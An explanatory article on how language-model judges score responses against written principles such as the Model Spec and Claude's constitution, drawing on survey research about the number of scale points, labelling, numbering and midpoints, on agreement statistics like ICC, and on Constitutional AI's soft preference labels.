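# Rating scales and rubric labels when language models score text against written principles

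## How a language model scores text against a written principle

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that answers questions and follows instructions by predicting what text comes next. The companies that build these models publish long documents about how the models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Much of each document consists of principles, which are written sentences or passages about how an AI system should behave.

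Nobody can check millions of responses against a long document of principles, so developers give much of the checking to another language model, called a judge. The judge receives the principle, a response and instructions, and returns a grade. The part of its prompt that explains what to grade and what each score means is called the rubric. Developers use the grades to measure how well a model follows the principles. They also use them to train the next model, which pushes that model towards whatever scores well.

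Whoever writes the rubric has to decide how many points the scale has, what to call each point, which points to describe, and whether to include a midpoint. Survey researchers have studied these choices for human raters for decades. Following one principle from its text to a training signal helps show where they matter when the rater is a language model.

### From the principle to a rubric

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a version of the principle "do not state guesses as facts". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that Claude should acknowledge its own uncertainty and convey its beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a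 hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

The two versions differ on lucky guesses. If a model has no idea of the answer, picks a number, states it flatly and happens to be right, its response is at the top of OpenAI's ranking but breaks Anthropic's rule. Under both versions, too much hedging is a fault, which the short version of the principle doesn't mention. A judge can't resolve these questions by reading more carefully, so the author of the rubric has to decide which reading to grade.

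Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a judge can check independently and reproducibly. They sort rubrics by how finely each one divides quality. A holistic rubric has one overall grade, an analytic rubric has a separate score for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into small yes-or-no propositions. For the guessing principle, an atomic item might be "the response gives an exact figure without a source".

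*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's suite of 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses of its Model Spec. Each prompt has a short rubric explaining what compliance means in that situation. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, gets the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and returns a score from 1 to 7 with a rationale. OpenAI takes the median of five scores and counts 6 and 7 as compliant. Guo and Wolfe found that the rubric made the grading more accurate, although in theory the Model Spec alone should be enough. They tested the rubrics on hypothetical responses that people had already labelled compliant or not, and looked into every case where the judge's verdict differed from the human label.

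Checks of this kind matter because a badly worded principle can produce bad scores. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge responses against an OpenAI statement on preventing imminent harm, which calls for disclaimers and generic advice. The judges marked responses as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. These judgments followed the statement's wording but not its purpose, and no choice of scale would have prevented that.

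### The same principle as three different questions

One of OpenAI's examples is a question about how many species of megafauna went extinct in the last ice age. The Model Spec accepts "over 100", introduced as an estimate, or an estimated range of 100 to 150. A flat statement that 127 species died out is a violation.

The simplest judge prompt asks whether the response follows the principle, yes or no. The two estimates get a yes and the 127 gets a no. This format is clear and takes little compute, but it merges cases that OpenAI wants to distinguish. OpenAI's examples use three labels, "Compliant", "Minor issues" and "Violation". A correct answer that hedges when the model could have been sure gets "Minor issues". Three labels still miss some differences in severity. Two wrong answers to another question are both violations, but a note marks the unhedged one as worse.

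A scale of 1 to 5 allows finer distinctions. Each point on it is a level, and the words that define a level are its anchor. The anchors for this principle might read as follows.

| Level | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | The response marks every guess as a guess. |
| 4 | It marks the guesses that matter, but a minor detail sounds firmer than the evidence allows. |
| 3 | It hedges in general terms, and the reader can't tell which claims are guesses. |
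| 2 | It states a guess flatly on the main point and hedges elsewhere. |
| 1 | It states a guess on the main point as fact and hedges nothing. |

Someone else could reasonably swap levels 2 and 3. A judge can use OpenAI's five ranked outcomes as a five-point scale, with "no answer" at the midpoint, only if it knows the right answer. My anchors would also be a poor substitute for that knowledge, because a judge still has to work out which claims are guesses.

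Ahmed and colleagues used both formats in one project. Their judges returned true or false in the audit, but the judge used in the search for test prompts scored from 1 to 5, because true-or-false verdicts were mostly "adherent" and provided little information to guide the search.

Both formats are pointwise, meaning the judge sees one response and grades it alone. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), also describes pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two responses and picks the one that follows the principle better. A pairwise prompt doesn't need levels or anchors, but the result doesn't give either response a level. If one response flatly claims 127 species and the other flatly claims 131, the judge may still pick a winner, and the record won't show that both broke the rule. Judges are also sensitive to which response comes first. The usual remedy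 is to ask twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the answers conflict.

### The likeliest level and the expected score

Language models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Just before a judge writes its grade, these probabilities form a distribution over the possible grades, so it produces this distribution as well as the written grade.

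For a yes-or-no question, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probability on all tokens that amount to "yes" and divides by the total on "yes" and "no" together:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{q(\text{yes})}{q(\text{yes}) + q(\text{no})}$$

Here $q$ is the summed probability of the tokens for each verdict. Two responses can both get a "yes", one with probability 0.55 and the other with 0.98, but the verdict alone doesn't show that difference.

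On a scale with several levels there are two common readings. One takes the likeliest level. The other takes the expected score, which is the sum of each level times its probability:

$$E = \sum_{k} k \, p_k$$

Suppose the judge, grading the "over 100" answer, assigns probabilities of 0.70 to level 5, 0.25 to level 4 and 0.05 to level 3. The expected score is 3.50 + 1.00 + 0.15 = 4.65. If it assigns 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 to the same levels for the "100 to 150" answer, the expected score is 4.35. Level 5 is the most likely level for both answers, so scoring by the most likely level produces a tie, while the expected score slightly favors the "over 100" answer. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the expected score usually matched human preferences better than the most likely level did.

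The calculation relies on the probabilities carrying some information, but sometimes they carry very little. In *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024), the judge put nearly 100% of the probability on a single answer, and the paper corrects for this by flattening the distribution before taking the average.

Reading a score from token probabilities also assumes that each score is one token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a check on a judge scoring from 0 to 100, whose first token was a single digit. Reading the probabilities at that position would have turned an 85 into an 8. Every response would then have failed the study's minimum score for coherence, and the software would have raised no error. A scale of 1 to 5 avoids this problem, which is a small practical reason to use short scales, regardless of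 how they affect the quality of judgments.

### From the score to a training signal

The model in training is called the policy. In the direct route, the policy writes a response, the judge gives it a score that serves as the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The other route uses preference labels, each recording which of two responses the judge preferred. A developer trains a reward model on many of these labels, and the model learns to score any response, with preferred responses tending to score higher. The developer then trains the policy against the reward model, as in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Pairwise judging produces preference labels directly. Pointwise scores can also produce them if one score is subtracted from the other. The two estimates above give a label in favour of "over 100", with a margin of 0.30. If the most likely levels are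 used instead, both responses score 5 and the pair yields no label.

### Correlation and absolute agreement

Researchers usually test whether a judge's scores track the principle by comparing them with the scores of careful human raters. The judge's scores can be close to the raters' in two quite different ways.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. The Pearson correlation of human scores $x_i$ and judge scores $y_i$ is

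$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages. It reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whichever line that is. Rank correlations, such as Spearman's and Kendall's, use only the order.

Absolute agreement is stricter, since it requires the same numbers. The standard measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer it to Pearson's correlation for comparing human and model grades, because Pearson's ignores shifts in calibration. For a single rater, with $n$ responses and $k$ raters, the formula is

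$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{(MS_I - MS_E) + k \, MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_R - MS_E)}$$

The three $MS$ terms are mean squares, which measure variation. $MS_I$ measures how much the responses differ from one another, $MS_R$ measures how much the raters' average scores differ, and $MS_E$ measures the remaining disagreement. The ICC is roughly the share of all variation that comes from real differences between responses.

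Now let people give five responses the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the judge gives them 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. Each judge score is exactly 2.5 plus half the human score, so the correlation is 1.0. For the ICC, $n$ is 5 and $k$ is 2, and the mean squares come to $MS_I = 2.8125$, $MS_R = 2.5$ and $MS_E = 0.3125$. Then

$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{2.8125 - 0.3125}{(2.8125 - 0.3125) + 2 \times 0.3125 + \frac{2}{5}(2.5 - 0.3125)} = \frac{2.5}{4} = 0.625$$

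The judge loses marks because it scores too leniently, averaging 4 where people average 3, and uses only the top half of the range.

A variant called the consistency ICC ignores the first fault by dropping the term that contains $MS_R$, and its value here is 0.8. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses this variant on the grounds that a constant offset is easy to correct, while a wrong ordering is not. That's a fair reason, but correcting the offset isn't enough in the example. Subtracting 1 from every judge score still leaves the top response at 4 and the bottom one at 2, while the human scores are 5 and 1. The human scores are twice the judge's score minus 5, and finding that formula requires human ratings to fit it to.

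Li and colleagues also report a normalised mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between judge and human scores divided by the width of the scale. In the example, the gaps are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 1. The scale is 4 points wide, so the error is 0.25.

Which measure matters depends on what the scores are for. For picking the best of several responses or making preference labels, only the order counts, and the lenient judge makes no errors because it ranks the responses as people do. But with a pass mark of 3, the judge passes all five responses, while people pass only three. Leniency also shifts averages. Guo and Wolfe report compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and those figures depend on the grader giving a 6 where a person would. A more lenient grader could raise both rates without changing the order of the two models.

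Rank correlation, which is more lenient than absolute agreement, is the measure most used in the literature, according to *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025). *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) considers a practitioner who deploys a judge only if its reliability coefficient clears a set threshold. If the threshold were 0.7, the judge in the example would pass on correlation and on the consistency ICC but fail on absolute agreement.

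Real judges seldom produce the perfect ordering in the example. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses from 0 to 100 and compared their scores with the average of nine human raters. The correlations were only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. LLaMA's scores differed from the human average by a mean of 27.71 points and were on average 23.04 points too high, so leniency accounts for much of its error. Qwen's differed by 18.64 points and were 9.54 too high. When Tiwari ran each grading three times, LLaMA gave the identical score every time for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen did for 92.3%. Both judges are weak by current standards and were grading the output of a very weak model, so the size of the errors may not carry over to better judges. But repeating the grading would not have exposed these errors,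 which became visible only in the comparison with human scores.

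## What survey experiments found about scale points, labels and midpoints

Survey researchers have argued about the format of rating scales since at least 1924, when Symonds proposed that raters agree best on a scale of seven levels. Most of their experiments compare formats on reliability and validity. Reliability is consistency, such as whether people give the same answer when asked the same question some weeks later (test–retest reliability). Validity is how well the answers reflect what the question is meant to measure. Answers can be reliable without being valid, as in Tiwari's experiment, where the small judges repeated their own scores almost perfectly but matched human raters poorly.

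### How many levels

Each extra level lets a rater record a finer difference, but it also narrows the gap between neighbouring levels, so two people with the same opinion become more likely to choose different ones. Beyond some number of levels, the added ambiguity outweighs the benefit of the added detail, and most of the dispute is over what that number is.

The gain in detail runs out quickly. Suppose people's opinions lie evenly along a line of length 1, a scale cuts the line into $k$ equal stretches, and everybody picks the correct stretch. The opinions have a variance of $1/12$. The variance inside each stretch, which the scale can't record, is $1/(12k^2)$. The share of the variance that rounding destroys is therefore

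$$\frac{1/(12k^2)}{1/12} = \frac{1}{k^2}$$

A scale with two levels loses 25% of the variance, one with three loses 11%, one with five loses 4% and one with seven loses 2%. Going from seven levels to 101 can therefore recover only the remaining 2 percentage points. Real opinions bunch together, and a scale with only one or two levels in the range where most opinions fall loses more than these figures.

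Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, found a similar curve by simulation. They generated answers to 30 items for samples of 50 to 500 respondents, with correlations between the items of 0.2 to 0.9, and varied the number of options from two to nine. Reliability and validity were worse below four options and scarcely improved from seven onwards, so they recommend four to seven. But simulated respondents don't confuse a 6 with a 7, so the method probably captures the benefit of extra levels and misses much of the harm. Lozano and colleagues warn that options people can't tell apart are likely to add new measurement error.

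Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, to rate five aspects of a shop or restaurant they had visited, such as promptness of service. Each person rated the same five aspects on eleven scales, in random order. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 levels, and the other had 101. Only the ends had labels, "very poor" and "very good". One to three weeks later, 129 of the respondents repeated the whole exercise. Respondents also rated the shop or restaurant overall, which Preston and Colman used to test the scales' validity, and said what they thought of each scale.

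| Number of levels | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with overall rating | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| "Quick to use" (0–100) | 86.6 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 82.9 | 77.8 | 70.6 |
| "Allowed you to express your feelings" (0–100) | 17.8 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 | 69.0 | 72.9 | 76.0 | 73.1 | 79.3 |

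Reliability rises to a plateau at around seven to ten levels and then falls. The drop from nine levels to 101 is statistically significant, and so is the difference between the three-level scale and each of the scales with six to eleven levels. The validity figures follow a similar pattern, but none of the differences between them is significant. They may also overstate the validity of the long scales, since the overall rating was itself a number from 0 to 100. Preston and Colman favour seven, nine or ten levels, and suggest five or even three when people are short of time.

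Weng (2004) compared scales with three to nine levels in a much larger group of 1,247 college students. Scales with few levels again tended to be less reliable, especially when reliability was measured by having the students answer the same items twice.

For agree–disagree questions, more levels can make the answers worse. Revilla, Saris and Krosnick (2009), in *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales*, a working paper that *Sociological Methods & Research* published in 2014, analysed more than 45,000 interviews from 23 countries in the European Social Survey. Random groups of respondents saw the same statements, on subjects such as immigration, with 5, 7 or 11 levels. The analysis treats each answer $Y$ as a mixture:

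$$Y = rT + e, \qquad T = vF + mM$$

Here $F$ is the opinion the question is about, $M$ is the respondent's habitual way of using that kind of scale, $e$ is random error, and $T$ is the part of the answer that isn't random. The quality of a question is $q^2 = r^2v^2$, the share of the variation in answers that comes from people's opinions.

Average quality was 0.533 with five levels, 0.394 with seven, and a further 0.011 lower with eleven. Between five and seven levels, reliability ($r^2$) barely changed, from 0.717 to 0.716, but validity ($v^2$) fell from 0.753 to 0.555. Each person used the longer scales consistently, but different people used them in different ways.

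Habits of this kind can make unrelated opinions appear correlated. If two opinions have a true correlation of 0.4, the averages above imply an observed correlation of 0.39 with five levels, which is close to the true value, and 0.48 with seven. But people's habits with the scale produce 0.18 of the 0.39 and 0.32 of the 0.48.

The experiment changed the labelling along with the number of levels. The five-level scale had words on every level, while the longer ones had words only at the ends. Revilla and colleagues estimated, using an earlier analysis of other surveys, that full labelling would raise the seven-level scale's figure only from 0.394 to 0.424. They did not test this, so their results only favour a fully labelled five-level scale over a longer scale with unlabelled middle levels.

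They also think agree–disagree questions are a special case, because respondents have to translate their opinion into agreement. Someone who thinks immigration is extremely bad for the economy may disagree with "immigration is bad for the economy" because it is too mild, and so give the same answer as someone who thinks immigration is good for the economy. A rubric can have the same flaw. If a judge rates how far it agrees that "the response expresses appropriate uncertainty", a low score could mean that the response stated guesses as facts or that it hedged everything.

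The usual advice on the number of points depends on whether a scale is unipolar, running from none of a quality to a lot of it, or bipolar, running from one extreme through neutral to its opposite. The survey company Researchscape replaces the various unipolar scales in its clients' drafts with five-point ones, citing work by Krosnick and Tahk. For bipolar scales, the common recommendation is seven points, with three on each side of the middle. Malhotra and colleagues (2009) found the highest validity with seven levels when they first asked people for a direction and then asked how strongly they felt.

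The principle about guessing can be scored on a scale of compliance, from none to full, or on a scale of confidence, from stating guesses as facts to hedging everything. The best response on the confidence scale is somewhere in the middle, so a rubric author who wants the top score to mean "best" needs the compliance scale.

The studies don't agree on a single best number of levels. Matell and Jacoby (1971) tested every length from 2 to 19 levels and found that reliability and validity didn't depend on it, while Garner (1960) argued for more than 20. *An overview of the scales' characteristics for 10 well-established face-to-face social science surveys* recommends at most five levels for agree–disagree questions and six to eleven for questions whose levels name the quality itself, such as "very bad" to "very good". Menold and Bogner (2016), in *Design of Rating Scales in Questionnaires*,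 recommend five to seven, partly because words for that many levels are easier to find. That's a sensible default for human raters. There is fairly good evidence against using two or three levels, but much weaker evidence for choosing seven over five, or nine over seven.

### Words on every level, or only at the ends

Every level of a fully labelled scale has a verbal label, while an end-labelled scale has labels only for the lowest and highest levels, so raters have to work out what the levels in between mean from their position.

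Two early experiments, Madden and Bourdon (1964) and Finn (1972), had people rate different types of jobs. According to the research consultancy MeasuringU, neither found that labelling every scale point made the ratings more reliable. MeasuringU adds that Madden and Bourdon used unusual layouts and an unusual way of assessing reliability, so their result is hard to compare with later ones.

Later work mostly favours full labelling. Weng's students gave more consistent answers on retest when every level had a label, and the systematic reviews that Menold and Bogner summarise report gains in both reliability and validity. The usual explanation is that labels make each level clearer, which helps people with less formal education most. But some large analyses found no gain from full labels. Andrews (1984) found lower reliability with them, and Alwin (1997) found no difference on seven-point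 scales.

In a US Census Bureau experiment reported in *Designing Response Scales in an Applied Setting*, Davis, Wellens and DeMaio interviewed 300 people by telephone about diet and health and repeated the key questions later in the same call. Full labels raised reliability for seven of ten agree–disagree questions, but only among people with some college education. They lowered it for three of six questions about importance, but only among less educated people, who should have benefited most. Davis and colleagues suspected that the wording of the labels was to blame, since "not too important" and "somewhat important" may have been wordy and hard to use.

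On average, more than 63% of the answers to their agree–disagree questions fell in the top category, which left little variation for any format to affect. An experiment on judges has the same problem if nearly every response in it deserves a 5.

The clearest advantage of labelling every scale point is that it protects against irrelevant cues. Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007), in *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales*, varied the shading of answer options in two web surveys, so that the two ends of the scale were either shades of one colour or different colours. They expected different colours to make the low end seem more extreme, because people assume that things that look different are further apart in meaning. Colour affected answers when only the ends of the scale were labelled, and the effect disappeared when every point had a label.

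Toepoel and Dillman (2011), in *Words, numbers, and visual heuristics in web surveys*, found the same with other cues. In one experiment they changed the spacing between options on a five-point scale, and in another they changed the colours and numbers at its ends. These changes altered answers only on scales that labelled only the end points. They propose that people rely on words first, then numbers, then appearance. A rubric given to a judge as plain text has no colours, but it still has incidental features, such as the numerals it uses and the order of its levels.

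The wording of labels also matters. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters of rating measures* examined why job performance ratings pile up at the high end and found that the labels were partly responsible. Commonly used sets of labels were more negative than people believed, so raters moved up the scale to avoid them. When the labels matched the range of performance in real life, the averages and the skew changed. A rubric author who calls level 3 "poor" may therefore get few 3s, regardless of how the responses compare with one another.

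### The numbers beside the words

*Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) showed that the numbers on a scale can change people's answers. Interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life, using a ladder with eleven rungs, from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. The rungs were numbered from 0 to 10 for a random part of the sample and from −5 to +5 for the rest.

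When the ladder's rungs were numbered 0 to 10, 34% of people placed themselves on the bottom six rungs (0 to 5). When the rungs were numbered −5 to 5, only 13% placed themselves on the bottom six (−5 to 0). With both ladders converted to 0–10, the average was 6.4 for the first numbering and 7.3 for the second. When the middle rung was numbered 5, 20% of people chose it, compared with 9% when it was numbered 0.

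Schwarz and colleagues think people used the numbers to interpret "not at all successful". The label suggests an absence of success beside a 0 and failure beside a −5. Someone who has had neither great successes nor failures might therefore choose a low number on the scale that starts at 0 and a higher position on the one that starts at −5.

A second and a third experiment count against the alternative explanation that people are too vain to give themselves a negative score. In the second, 101 students rated either their own success or their parents', and the −5 to +5 numbering raised both ratings by a similar amount. In the third, 22 students read another person's answer about his health and guessed how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 1.0 visits on average when the answer was 1 on a scale of 0 to 10, and 2.2 when it was −4, the same position on a scale of −5 to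 +5. The third sample was very small, but these students had no reason to flatter themselves because they were judging someone else.

A recent experiment found a shift in the opposite direction. Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, asked 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain to rate the effects of climate change on eleven levels from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". For the effect on people in the world, 71% chose one of the five lowest levels when the scale was numbered from 0 to 10, compared with 82% when it was numbered from −5 to +5. Negative numbers lowered the averages on all five questions, though the effects were small.

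The two results are compatible if a minus sign makes the lower half of a scale mean "bad" instead of "little". People who don't see themselves as failures would then avoid the lower half, and people who think climate change is harmful would use it more. A general dislike of negative numbers can't explain both results. Renumbering a scale can also change answers when no minus signs are involved. Bottoni and Aizpurua cite a Pew Research experiment in which changing a political left–right scale from 0–6 to 1–7 moved answers towards the lower end and away from the middle.

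The same numbering can raise scores on one question and lower them on another, so no constant correction would work for every rubric. Schwarz and colleagues advise starting the scale at zero when it measures the amount of one quality, and running it from negative to positive when it measures a pair of opposites. Menold and Bogner prefer to avoid negative numbers altogether.

### The middle of the scale

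Removing the midpoint forces people to take a side, which is useful if they have an unstated leaning but harmful if they are really neutral.

When survey experiments added a middle option, between 6% and 23% of respondents chose it, according to the World Bank's Development Impact blog's summary of a review by Lietz. Most of these respondents would otherwise have agreed or disagreed weakly. Schuman and Presser (1981) found that adding a middle option left the balance between the two sides roughly unchanged. Other researchers found that it shifted the balance, but in no consistent direction.

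These experiments can't show why people choose the middle. The best-known explanation is satisficing, a term that Krosnick applied to surveys in 1991. Respondents who satisfice give an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one, usually because they are tired or uninterested, and the middle of a scale is easy to defend. If this explanation is right, offering a midpoint encourages satisficing. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) similarly describes a "no opinion" option as a possible way for people who could have answered to avoid doing so.

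In *Middle alternatives revisited* (2014), Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked each respondent in a British survey of 3,113 people one of three questions, about the European Commission's performance, the importance of nanotechnology or the safety of genetically modified food. They then asked those who chose the "neither/nor" midpoint whether they had an opinion right in the middle or no real opinion.

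Most respondents who picked the midpoint had no opinion. After coders had sorted the unclear replies, 79% of midpoint answers about the European Commission meant "don't know", as did 84% of those about nanotechnology and 69% of those about modified food. Only 18%, 13% and 26%, respectively, were neutral. On the European Commission, 30% of all respondents picked the midpoint, but only about one in twenty were neutral.

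People who concealed a "don't know" in the midpoint reported more interest in politics or science than those who admitted it straight away, although for nanotechnology the difference narrowly missed significance. This doesn't fit satisficing very well, because if people chose the midpoint out of boredom, the least interested should do it most. Sturgis and colleagues conclude that those who concealed a "don't know" felt they ought to have an opinion and were saving face. The label made this easier, since a person with no opinion can truthfully say "I neither agree nor disagree".

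In a second survey of 2,084 people, half saw a "don't know" option on the card. On the European Commission question, the option raised "don't know" answers by seven percentage points but didn't change the number of midpoint answers or hidden "don't knows". The extra "don't knows" came from people who would otherwise have taken a side.

Sturgis and colleagues chose obscure subjects to find enough people without opinions, so the percentages are close to a worst case. Using the midpoint to mean "don't know" also does less damage in some settings. Menold and Bogner cite a study of personality questionnaires in which people often did this, with no effect on reliability or validity. Both papers favour keeping a midpoint, and Sturgis and colleagues want a better label for it than "neither/nor".

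The best midpoint label depends on the scale. On a two-directional scale, the middle can mean indifference or equal parts good and bad. Höhne and Krebs (2020) point out in *Mismatching middle options* that "neither/nor" doesn't belong on a one-directional scale, where the middle should mean a moderate amount. In a rubric for the guessing principle, an unlabeled 3 out of 5 could mean partial compliance, a response that hedges well in one place and badly in another, or a case where the judge can't tell which claims are guesses. If the developer averages the scores or trains on them, all three are treated as equally good.

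### Anchors taken from examples of behaviour

Raters must decide for themselves what labels such as "good" and "fair" mean. In 1963, Smith and Kendall proposed replacing these labels with short descriptions of what people do on the job. They developed the method for rating nurses, and psychologists now call such scales behaviourally anchored rating scales.

The method relies on people who know the work. One group names the qualities that matter and writes examples of good, middling and poor behaviour for each. A second group sees the examples without their headings and assigns each one to a quality. The scale's designers discard any example that the second group doesn't assign to its original quality. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, because it resembles translating a text into another language and back to check for changes. Raters then place the remaining examples on the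 scale, and the designers keep those that different raters put in about the same place.

Sprecher (1965), in *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents*, applied the idea to engineers. A dissertation by Finley (1975) used retranslation on behavioural anchors and compared specific anchors with more general ones. A fair test of whether the behavioural examples themselves improve ratings compares two scales for the same qualities, one with the examples and one without, as in *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974).

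Retranslation takes little effort to try on a rubric. In the five-level scale for the guessing principle, the order of two levels was doubtful, with vague hedging at level 3 and a flat guess on the main point at level 2. An author could shuffle the five descriptions, remove the numbers and ask several people to put them in order. If half of them swap those two, levels 2 and 3 have no agreed order, and a judge that disagrees with human raters there may not be at fault.

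A behavioural anchor for level 1 might read "The response answers a question about how many species died out with an exact figure it has no source for, and shows no sign of doubt." This is easier to apply than "poor calibration", but a judge may look for exact figures and overlook an unsupported claim that contains no number.

### What the human causes would predict for a judge

A judge usually grades each response in a fresh prompt, so earlier responses don't affect how it grades later ones. If people choose the midpoint because they are tired or bored, a judge shouldn't drift towards it over a long batch. If it still gives most responses the same level, that needs another explanation, such as a habit from its training or responses that really are alike. A judge might still satisfice for a different reason. People also take shortcuts when a question is hard, and a judge that has to write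 its grade immediately does less computation than one that reasons first. If reasoning first spreads the grades out and brings them closer to those of human raters, that would give the shortcut explanation some support.

Face-saving should have little effect on a model judge's scores, since there is no interviewer to impress, though the model may have learned from human writing to sound as if it has an opinion. But the midpoint label is also ambiguous. "Neither follows nor breaks the principle" can reasonably describe a response the judge can't assess, just as "neither agree nor disagree" can describe a person with no opinion. Some midpoint scores could therefore be unclear cases even without face-saving, and a follow-up question like the one Sturgis and colleagues used would show how many.

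Of the reasons people's ratings change with the scale, reading meaning into the numbers is the most likely to apply to language models, because it doesn't require tiredness or embarrassment. Models learn from text full of school marks, star ratings and scores out of ten, where a 7 out of 10 already has a meaning. If a model used as a judge draws on those associations, its grades should shift when the numbers change but the descriptions don't, and shift less when every level has a description. Reversing the scale so that 1 is best is a harder test, because the usual meaning of the numbers then contradicts the descriptions.

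Model judges should also have trouble telling neighbouring levels apart, but there is no reason to expect their limit to match the human one. The case for seven levels rests partly on Miller's 1956 argument about human perception and memory, that people can distinguish about seven categories. A judge might distinguish twelve levels or only three. On a scale with more levels than it can distinguish, it would either leave most of the levels unused or give similar responses different, neighbouring scores.

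The better way to find that limit for a model judge is to check whether extra levels bring its scores closer to those of careful human raters. Much of the human evidence relies instead on whether ratings are repeatable. Preston and Colman, for example, compared scales by asking people again two weeks later, and Tiwari's judges would have looked excellent by that test.

Short scales may also lose less detail when the judge is a language model than when it is a person. A person has to round to a whole level, which causes the loss of $1/k^2$. A model's expected score can fall between levels, at 3.4 for example, so five levels might preserve most of the detail that a person would need nine or ten to record. The model loses this advantage if it puts nearly all its probability on one level, because its expected score is then close to a whole level.

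## How Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards turned principles into training scores

Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in 2024 each published a way to train a model on written principles without a long rating scale. Anthropic had a judge choose between two responses, while OpenAI had a judge answer yes-or-no questions about one response. Both used the judge's probabilities in training, not just its answers.

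### One principle, two responses

*Constitutional AI* describes how Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The model first criticised and revised its own harmful answers, and Anthropic trained it on the revisions. The labelling then went like this:

1. The model receives a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer and writes two responses.
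2. The software draws one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks which response is less harmful, and tells the judge to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.
3. The judge sees the conversation, the principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B), and then the words "The answer is:". A few worked examples come before all this, each with its own randomly drawn principle.
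4. The software reads the probabilities of (A) and (B) and rescales them so that they add up to 1.

If the judge puts 0.60 on (A), 0.20 on (B) and the rest on other tokens, the soft label for (A) is 0.75, whereas a hard label would record only that (A) won.

The reward model then learns from these labels. Suppose it gives the responses rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, and $p$ is the label for (A). Reward models of this kind usually minimise

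$$L = -p \ln \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \ln\big(1 - \sigma(r_A - r_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = p$, which means

$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The training loss is lowest when the two rewards differ by 1.10 for a label of 0.75, and by only 0.20 for a label of 0.55. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart until something else stops it.

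Anthropic made 182,831 of these comparisons, one for each prompt, and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Anthropic suggested that this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 75% probability were right about 75% of the time. A check on test questions with known answers supported this.

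### Why reasoning made the labels extreme

Anthropic also tried letting the judge reason before answering, which made larger models noticeably more accurate on 438 test comparisons. But the reasoning usually ended by naming the better response. By the time the judge reached its answer, the choice was already in its own text, and the probability of (A) measured little more than whether the judge would repeat itself. Nearly all the labels came out close to 0 or 1. (Grades on a numerical scale can lose their spread after reasoning in the same way.)

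The judge's uncertainty now appears as variation in the argument it writes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the reasoning favours (A) in three attempts out of five. Each attempt yields a label close to 0 or 1, while the average over all five is about 0.6. Averaging five attempts slightly improved accuracy on the test comparisons, but doing it for the training labels would have taken more than 900,000 reasoned judgments instead of 182,831.

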